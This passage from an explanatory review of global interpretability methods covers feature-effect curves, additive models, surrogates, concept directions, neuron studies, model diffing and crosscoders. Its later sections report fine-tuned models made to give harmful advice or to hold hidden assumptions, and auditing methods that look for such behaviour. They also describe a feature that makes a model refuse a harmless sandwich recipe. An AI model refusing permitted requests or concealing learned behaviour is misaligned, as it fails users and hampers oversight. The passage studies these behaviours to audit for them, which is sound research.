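The two methods can agree even when features are correlated. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, both methods recover those functions, up to a constant. For f = X₁ in the worked example, both give a line of slope 1 for X₁ and a flat line for X₂. A plot of the average output among examples with a given value of X₂ is best avoided, because it has a slope of 0.9 even though the model never uses X₂.

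With flexible models, the curves can also differ because partial dependence uses impossible inputs, as permutation importance does. Apley drew 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, set Y = X₁ + X₂² without noise, and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. Where X₁ was about 0.2, partial dependence was much too high because it averaged over pairs with a low X₁ and a high X₂, where the tree had no training data and its predictions were far too high. The ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, a line for X₁ and a parabola for X₂. Apley then added noise and fitted neural networks to 50 fresh datasets. Partial dependence was of little use on many of them, even though the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

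Apley judges the curves by how closely they match the true relationship. But, as with permutation importance, someone auditing the fitted tree may prefer a curve that includes the corners that contain no data.

### Interactions behind a flat average

Features can also hide each other's effects when they are independent. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples from

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

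where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of X₂ is −5 for half of the examples and +5 for the other half. They fitted boosted decision trees, and the partial dependence of X₂ was nearly flat. The ICE curves formed a cross, with about half of them rising and half falling. ALE would not have helped, since the slopes average to zero at every value of X₂.

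A permutation importance score would have shown that X₂ matters. For a model that had learned this formula exactly, shuffling X₂ raises the expected squared error by 16.7, while shuffling X₁ raises it by only 0.03, even though X₁ has the steeper partial dependence curve. In an additive model, a flat curve means that the feature has no effect, so a flat curve together with a high permutation score always indicates an interaction. Comparing the two takes little extra work.

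Goldstein and colleagues suggest two other plots for when ICE curves are hard to compare. A centred plot shifts all the curves to start from the same point, and a derivative plot shows their slopes. They tried both on a random forest that predicted median house prices in Boston census tracts. The average curve for the age of the houses was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The slopes showed that age had almost no effect below about 60, but above that, predicted prices rose with age in some tracts and fell in others. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, predicted prices mostly rose with age in tracts with larger homes and fell in tracts with smaller ones.

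When there are too many curves to inspect, it is useful to summarise their spread in a single number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) takes the variance of the individual effects around the average curve at each value of the feature, averages these variances over the feature's values, and takes the square root. If each curve is first shifted so that its mean is zero, this gives about 2.9 for X₂ in the formula above and 0 for X₁. To identify the other feature in the interaction, the analyst still has to colour the curves, as with the Boston houses, or plot pairs of features.

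### Additive models that people can read directly

All of these curves are summaries of a model that has some other form. In a generalised additive model (GAM), the curves are the model:

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds, so each curve shows how much a feature's value adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To allow for interactions, developers can add a few terms that each depend on two features, and readers can view these terms as heat maps.

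Explainable boosting machines, from the open-source package InterpretML, are a popular modern version. They build each curve from many small decision trees. The algorithm cycles through the features, adding a small tree on one feature at a time to correct some of the remaining error. It repeats this on resampled data, and the variation between repetitions gives error bars. To choose which pairs of features to include, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, first fitted the best model without interactions, then ranked all possible pairs by how well they explained the remaining error, and kept as many as cross-validation supported.

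A flat curve in an additive model cannot hide an interaction, but a single curve can still mislead when features are correlated. Because the algorithm processes the features in turn, income and card limit would tend to split the jump at the cut-off. Each curve would show exactly what the model computes, but someone who read only one would underestimate how much a high income and its matching limit help together.

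### The pneumonia case

The best-known use of such curves began with a project in the mid-1990s. Its aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

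The team was also evaluating a method that learned rules people could read, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. If hospitals had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have missed the intensive care that lowered their risk.

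The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnancy, which might also lead to more aggressive treatment and so appear to lower risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could correct that by changing the sign of one weight.

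Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pairwise terms to data on 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again associated asthma with lower risk. They could delete the asthma term, or have an expert redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other curves. Retraining without the feature is less safe, since correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of the pattern.

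The curves also exposed problems nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, notes that the team had not known about the chest pain problem because the 1990s rule learner had produced no rule about it. The curve for heart rate had a gap because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, while 91% had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

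Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, have since measured these effects using pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were over 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. They found these effects with every type of model they used. They also used odd curves to look for problems in treatment. In intensive-care data, patients with sodium levels above 155 died less often than those at 145, which is far closer to normal. Doctors gave more fluids and electrolytes to patients with very high levels, so the moderately ill may have been undertreated.

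The asthma curve showed only that something was wrong, and explaining it took medical knowledge. An expert can't read the correct value off the curve either, because few asthmatics in the data went without intensive treatment. Test accuracy can't guide the correction, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care. Correcting the asthma term will, if anything, lower the model's accuracy on those patients.

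### Surrogate trees and rule lists

If a model is not readable, an analyst can fit a readable one, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The idea goes back at least to Craven and Shavlik in 1995, and the surrogate is often a small decision tree. The analyst runs a set of inputs through the original model, records its outputs, and trains the tree to predict those outputs instead of the true labels. At each step, the training algorithm adds the yes-or-no question that best separates the outputs, and it stops while the tree is still small enough to read.

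Another common form is the rule list, in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. RBC Borealis' *Explainability II*, an overview from the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. Researchers learned this list directly from the data, but one can also fit a list to another model's outputs, as with a tree.

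Fidelity measures how well the surrogate s imitates the model f. For yes-or-no decisions it is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs it is

R² = 1 − Σ(s(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a surrogate that always returned the average would score 0.

Both versions are averages over a particular set of inputs, so a high value on one set may not hold on another. In the bank's home region, the rule "approve if income is at least 32,000 and there is no bankruptcy" agrees with the model on every applicant. In the new region, where card limits no longer follow income, the model approves everyone without a bankruptcy, but the surrogate still rejects anyone earning less than 32,000. If half of the applicants earn less than that, fidelity drops from 100% to about 50%. The surrogate used the wrong feature,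 income, even when its fidelity on the test data was perfect.

The worked example gives the same result for R². If the model is f = X₁ and the surrogate may use only X₂, the best surrogate is 0.9X₂, with an R² of 0.81. If the correlation disappears in a new population, R² falls to 1 − 1.81 = −0.81, which is far worse than always guessing the average.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found such failures in transformers, the networks behind language models. They kept the original network, rather than training a surrogate tree, and simplified part of its attention mechanism, which determines which earlier symbols the network uses at each position. One method compressed the vectors that the mechanism compares, and another replaced each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones.

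One study trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting, and tested whether they chose the right closing bracket. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, a network compressed to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the compressed version often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied only the compressed version would have underestimated the original. Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When the attention mechanism was forced to use only its highest-scoring symbol, the simplified network matched the original everywhere except on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where it did slightly better.

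They suggest that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. This was enough for familiar strings, but new ones required finer distinctions. Networks trained on Java code showed a similar gap when tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so a shift in the data does not always make a simplification less faithful.

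These networks were small, and extending the result from compressed attention to surrogate trees is an analogy. The analogy is a good one because the bank's surrogate fails for the same reason. Fitting only requires the simple model to match the original on the inputs supplied, and many different simple models can do that.

One remedy is to fit and test the surrogate on invented inputs that break the correlations, which would expose the income rule in the bank's case. But a small tree has only a few splits, and fitting it to invented inputs may use some of them on applicants who could not exist. It seems better to fit the surrogate on realistic data and then report its fidelity separately on each kind of shifted data that the model might be used on.

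### The case for a readable model from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a more radical conclusion in 2019. As RBC Borealis summarises her criticism, developers should probably train a readable model in the first place if one will do the job well. This argument is hard to refute for surrogates. A surrogate is wrong about the model wherever the two disagree, and if they agree everywhere that matters, the surrogate could replace the model, which would remove any concern about fidelity.

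On tables of named medical variables, additive models have been about as accurate as less readable models. Caruana and colleagues' additive model beat the less readable methods they tried on pneumonia. When they predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days, it had an AUC of 0.7833, against 0.7835 for boosted trees. Lengerich and colleagues also found additive models about as accurate as neural networks on their pneumonia data. RBC Borealis accepts that readable models are less accurate in general, and in the 1990s the gap on one of the pneumonia datasets was large, but much of that gap came from comparing neural networks with linear models. The evidence for additive models doesn't carry over to photographs or text, where a curve for each pixel or word would be useless.

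The pneumonia case proves less than people think. Partial dependence didn't exist in the mid-1990s. With it, the team could have drawn the neural network's curves for asthma and the other 45 features in an afternoon. They would also have needed ICE curves to catch effects limited to some patients, but the asthma pattern was an average effect, so partial dependence would have shown it. The additive model's advantages are that its curves describe it completely and that people can edit them.

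Readability also has practical limits. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues suggest showing data counts and links to medical references beside each one. An auditor also rarely gets to choose the model. But for a developer with a table of named features, Rudin's argument still seems right as a default. The developer would train an additive model first and use something less readable only if it is clearly more accurate.

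### Small sets of features that nearly fix the output

A different kind of summary leaves out shapes and rules and lists only the features that settle the output. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of features S a global sufficient reason if, for any inputs x and z,

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x)

If the features in S keep their values, replacing all the others with values from any other input never changes the decision. For the bank's model, S consists of the card limit and the bankruptcy record.

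They prove that every model has exactly one smallest set of this kind. If two sets are each sufficient, then so are the features they have in common, so an analyst can drop features one at a time in any order and always end with the same set. A single decision, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal explanations. This changes how hard the smallest set is to find, at least for models with yes-or-no inputs:

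| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

None of the "complete" problems has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and researchers believe that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete ones are harder still. The result for linear classifiers complicates the idea that some models are readable, because working out which features could ever matter is hard in the worst case, even though anyone can see what each weight does for one applicant.

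However, the strict definition is rarely useful, because one odd input is enough to force a feature into the set, and the set may then contain nearly every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a weaker version. Suppose x is a random input and z is a second input drawn from those that share x's values on S. The set S is sufficient at level δ if the model gives x and z the same output with probability at least δ.

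Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a limit of at least 8,000, and bankruptcies are equally common in both halves. Two applicants with the same low limit always get the same decision. Two with the same high limit get the same decision with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98. The card limit alone therefore scores 0.99, and the bankruptcy record alone scores about 0.5. But income also scores 0.99, because applicants with equal incomes have equal limits. Like conditional SAGE, this version gives credit to features the model never uses, unless the analyst draws the features independently.

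The softer version can have exponentially many minimal sets, but one of them is easy to find. If outputs are coded as +1 and −1, the score equals ½(1 + the average of m²), where m is the mean output among inputs that share their values on S. Adding a feature to S splits these groups into smaller ones, which cannot lower the average of m². An analyst can therefore start with all features and keep removing the least useful one until any further removal would push the score below δ. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that computes its outputs in polynomial time.

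For single decisions, the same problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, because adding a feature to the explanation can lower the share of cases that get the same decision. For example, suppose an applicant with a bankruptcy and a limit of 12,000 is refused. About half of all applicants are refused, but only 1% of those with the same limit are.

Finding the smallest set at level δ is harder. If the features are independent, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For explanations of single decisions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

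Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a fixed dataset covers a tiny part of the input space, and that adding features one by one misses those that matter only in combination. Their method looks for the highest-scoring set of at most k features, for a fixed k. It queries the model on chosen inputs, estimates how much of the variation in the model's output each combination of features accounts for, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to k remaining features. With high probability, the chosen set's score is within a chosen margin of the highest possible. The running time grows polynomially with the total number of features but exponentially with k.

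They designed one test to defeat the step-by-step method, in which one feature helped slightly by itself and the others helped only when all were used together. The step-by-step method chose the first feature and stopped there in 28 of 30 runs, while their method found the right set every time. The difference was much smaller on neural networks trained on nine real datasets, where their method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the step-by-step method in 211. When the step-by-step method missed the best set, its score was at most about 0.02 worse. For five features on the datasets they report in detail, their method took between 4 and 41 minutes, while the step-by-step method took a fraction of a second. Most analysts of ordinary tables can use the step-by-step method and keep the slower one for when they suspect that features act only in combination.

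In these experiments, both methods assume that features are independent, which can produce impossible inputs. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, the best three features were whether the person was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences, and whether they were under 25. Together they scored 0.86, but because each feature was drawn independently, some of the sampled people used to calculate that score were both over 31 and under 25.

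## Explaining the overall behaviour of image and language models

The methods described so far need tables in which each column means the same thing in every row. Photographs and text have no such columns. The central pixel may show a zebra's flank in one photograph and sky in another, so a partial dependence curve for that pixel would be meaningless. Shuffling that pixel's values across photographs would hardly change a classifier's output, because the neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so every pixel's importance would be close to zero. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token's contribution depends heavily on the tokens around it.

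A global explanation therefore needs better units of explanation. Some researchers look for them inside the network, in directions, learned features or single neurons. Others describe in ordinary sentences how one model's outputs differ from another's, without examining the network's internals.

### Concept directions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of d activations is a point in d-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept people can name, such as stripes.

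TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, uses these directions to find out whether a concept matters to a whole class, for example whether stripes matter to "zebra". The analyst works in five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
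3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept direction v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute how fast the network's zebra output h rises as the activations a(x) move along v: sensitivity of x = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a sensitivity above zero. This is the TCAV score.

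A score of 0.9 means that slightly more "stripes" would raise the zebra output for 90% of zebra photographs. Any collection of images yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues refit the direction against many random sets of images and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5.

Steps 1 to 3 alone make a probe, which shows only that the activations carry some information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, stress that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the concept, and they cite work in which probes recovered information from randomised embeddings. TCAV is better because step 4 involves the network's output.

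TCAV is still vulnerable to correlated features. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ for stripes and a₂ for grass, and the zebra output is simply a₂. If most of the striped example images show animals standing on grass, the fitted direction for stripes might be (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is then 0.6 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1, although the zebra output does not depend on stripes. Images of striped shirts, curtains and fish would instead give a direction close to (1, 0) and a sensitivity close to zero, so the result depends heavily on the choice of example images.

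The score also counts only whether each effect is positive, regardless of its size, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores higher than one with a huge positive effect on 80% of them. Because the sensitivity is a gradient, it describes the effect of very small changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if the stripes were gone.

### Sparse autoencoders

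TCAV can test only concepts that someone thought of. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without a list of concepts. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), they are based on the ideas that networks represent concepts as directions and that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

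A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. Its encoder turns the activations a into a much longer list of feature strengths fᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the few that remain:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the directions dᵢ and the constant b to reduce the squared error of this reconstruction, while a penalty or a fixed cap limits how many strengths are above zero. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for that feature. To check the label, analysts "steer" the model being explained by adding a multiple of dᵢ to its activations, then see whether the output changes as the label suggests. The labelled features, with how often each one is active over a large body of text, form a kind of global description of the model.

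There are serious doubts about how much such a list reveals. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations of a finished model, which doesn't require it to find the features the model computes with. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that autoencoders with different random seeds produce different features, and that random baselines did as well as fully trained autoencoders on two common kinds of test. A single feature that passes a steering test can still be informative, but the whole list is a poor inventory of what the model represents.

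### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because interpreting single neurons seemed hopeless. The AI developer Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example of a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. People call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons were interpretable, researchers would not need to train a second network to find units, and the units would certainly be part of the model's own computation. In a transformer, a neuron computes one number from the current state at a position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the state, so each neuron has its own direction.

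Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are more interpretable than earlier work had concluded. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

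On this view, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also attributes the mixing to the architecture of early image models. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. If this result holds up, the learning algorithm affects how easy a model is to interpret as well as which features it uses.

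Cammarata admits that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how weak an activation must be before the analyst ignores it and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron that responds to Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the passages the judge had to rule out were random text. In a harder test, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used the descriptions to simulate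 neurons token by token where they fire strongly, and the simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. They used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

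The words "at once" are important here. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that trigger it have little else in common, and an automated description of when it fires didn't mention John. So the 1% figure is compatible with the original complaint that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It suggests that analysts should have labelled neurons by what they write rather than by what triggers them.

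In a sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four model families without a mixture-of-experts design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The group also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a subnetwork that processes every token, which the original test had left untouched.

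This reply doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately. But it matters more for global explanations than the argument over percentages. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 lines for each token, so someone would still have to group and summarise the neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to decompose models fully into readable components, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its priorities have moved substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

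### Describing how two models differ

Developers rarely need a complete description of a new model. They usually have an older version that they know fairly well, and they want to find out what changed. Model diffing searches for systematic differences in behaviour between two models without naming them in advance. (Shah and colleagues' *ModelDiff*, despite its name, compares learning algorithms, using datamodels that predict a model's output from which training examples it saw.)

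Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use a pipeline that needs only the two models' answers:

1. Collect one response from each model to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model list the differences between the two responses to each prompt.
3. Replace the models' names with a placeholder and cluster the differences by meaning. Without the placeholder, "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" might land in separate clusters.
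4. Have a language model summarise each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The hypothesis is assigned to whichever model most of the differences pointed to, and clusters with a majority below 65% are dropped.
5. Test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge model sees both responses in random order and decides which one shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. It doesn't know which answer the hypothesis predicts.

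For each test prompt, the verdict J is 1 if the judge picks the predicted model, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if it picks neither. Over n prompts,

frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Frequency is how often the behaviour occurs, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model when it does. Earlier work combined the two into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that occurs on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that occurs on every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

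Kempf and colleagues tried the pipeline on three pairs of models. In two pairs, the second model was a copy of the first that researchers had deliberately altered by fine-tuning (further training). One altered model was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and such training tends to make models behave badly in other areas too. The other was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair consisted of the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025. The table shows some of the hypotheses.

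| Model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | Gives shorter, less detailed responses | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

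The harmful-advice hypothesis shows why the two measures should be kept separate. Its merged score is 0.034, while the short-response hypothesis scores 0.73, so the most worrying change in the model would rank far below a change in response length. However, the harmful-advice hypothesis's perfect accuracy is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and 17 correct verdicts out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 80%.

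Direct measurement confirmed several of the findings. The fine-tuned Qwen's responses averaged 68.1 tokens, down from 495.8. Between the Gemini versions, the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge's frequency of 11.4% for tables is close to the measured difference of 13.2 percentage points. This is some evidence that the judge is reliable, although tables are among the easiest features to detect.

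They compared this pipeline with one that uses a sparse autoencoder to find differences. That method feeds both models' responses to a third "reader" model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's responses. The two methods had broadly similar accuracy and frequency, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For example, the language model wrote that the Gemini preview uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The autoencoder method also missed the sevenfold drop in Qwen's response length, but it picked up the increase in mathematical notation more directly.

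Both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, though they did find that its answers were shorter and more repetitive, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the training had worked, because the model assumed the user was a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption. When they sampled 200 responses to each of these prompts from each model, fewer than 7% of responses assumed the user was a woman, and the original model made this assumption at least as often as the fine-tuned one. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

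So the outputs contained almost no sign of the assumption. An auditor who suspected it could write prompts about clothes and weddings, but that gives up the main advantage of model diffing, which is finding things nobody suspected. Like the importance scores, the result describes the model's behaviour on one population of inputs. The judge was also unreliable on this question. It classified one response with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and a nearly identical response as neutral.

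### Adding a statistical test

Kempf and colleagues report accuracies without testing whether each one could be due to chance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add such a test. They group prompts by topic and hold some out in each group for validation. A language model uses about 20 pairs of responses from a group to propose one hypothesis about how the two models being compared differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and a single held-out response, without a label showing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the behaviour described for each model. A rank test then checks whether the scores separate the two compared models. A correction for multiple testing limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted hypotheses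 to 5%.

To test whether the method finds known differences, they compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona correctly, even though all the prompts were about other traits. This is a good result, but an instruction to adopt a persona probably changes outputs much more than most fine-tuning does.

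They then compared three real models with altered versions. The number of accepted hypotheses varied a lot with the alteration and the prompts:

| Alteration | Accepted on 135 personality topics | Accepted on 50 groups of prompts about people and social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama's weights | 41 | 37 |
| Making Llama "unlearn" Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

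The zero is valuable because we couldn't trust a method that always found something. The most surprising result came from the model with ten edited facts, which kept drifting into politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union and turned entertainers into political figures. One of the edits was about Tirana, Albania's capital. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change in this model.

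Pope and colleagues explain that accepting a sentence means only that it helps a reader tell the two models apart. Some of its clauses may still be false. Longer descriptions give the reader more information, so the method favours sentences that combine several differences. For anyone deciding whether to release a model, the best approach seems to be to run this test first and then measure the important claims directly, as Kempf and colleagues did with tables and response length.

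### Crosscoders

Crosscoders compare the models' internals instead of their outputs. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models, A and B, at the same time. It reads both models' activations on the same text, computes one shared list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Each feature i therefore has a direction in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the lengths of these directions show which model it belongs to:

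relative norm = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means only model A has the feature, and a value near 0.5 means both models do. Training favours shared features because they help rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some features for each model and fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures. One feature found only in Qwen tracked alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made the model produce propaganda, and turning it down made the model answer more truthfully. A feature found only in Llama had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Earlier work had led them to expect ideological features, but they had not expected a feature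 that another comparison found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controls refusals over copyright. Turning this feature up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend crosscoders only for screening, for good reasons. Most of the features that appeared exclusive to one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Across three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the narrower pro-China features appeared only twice. A feature can also be exclusive because of how the models represent something, so Llama may well contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a matching direction. A crosscoder also doesn't show where a feature came from, which requires tracing it to the training data.

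Examining a model's internals could in principle reveal habits that rarely show in its outputs, and Kempf and colleagues think it might have exposed the gender assumption. But that case involved a model and its fine-tuned copy, and Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with such pairs in early experiments. Comparing neurons may work better, because each neuron in the copy has a counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared these counterparts and found that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

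Methods that use only a model's outputs may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Language models built to expose concepts

The case for training a readable model from the start was weak for text, because a curve for each word would be useless. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, try to get around this by building named concepts into the model. Their Steerling-8B has a "concept module" between the main network and the final layer that chooses tokens. The module splits the network's internal state h into three parts:

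h = (known concepts) + (unknown concepts) + (remainder)

The known part is a sum Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, where Kᵢ is a learned direction for concept i and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the concept is present. The unknown part has the same form, but its concepts have no names. The final layer is linear, so concept i adds exactly kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y) to the score of token y, where W_y is the final layer's weight vector for that token. For example, if "Mediterranean cuisine" has strength 0.8 and the dot product of its direction with the weight vector for "olive" is 2.5, it adds 2 to the score of "olive".

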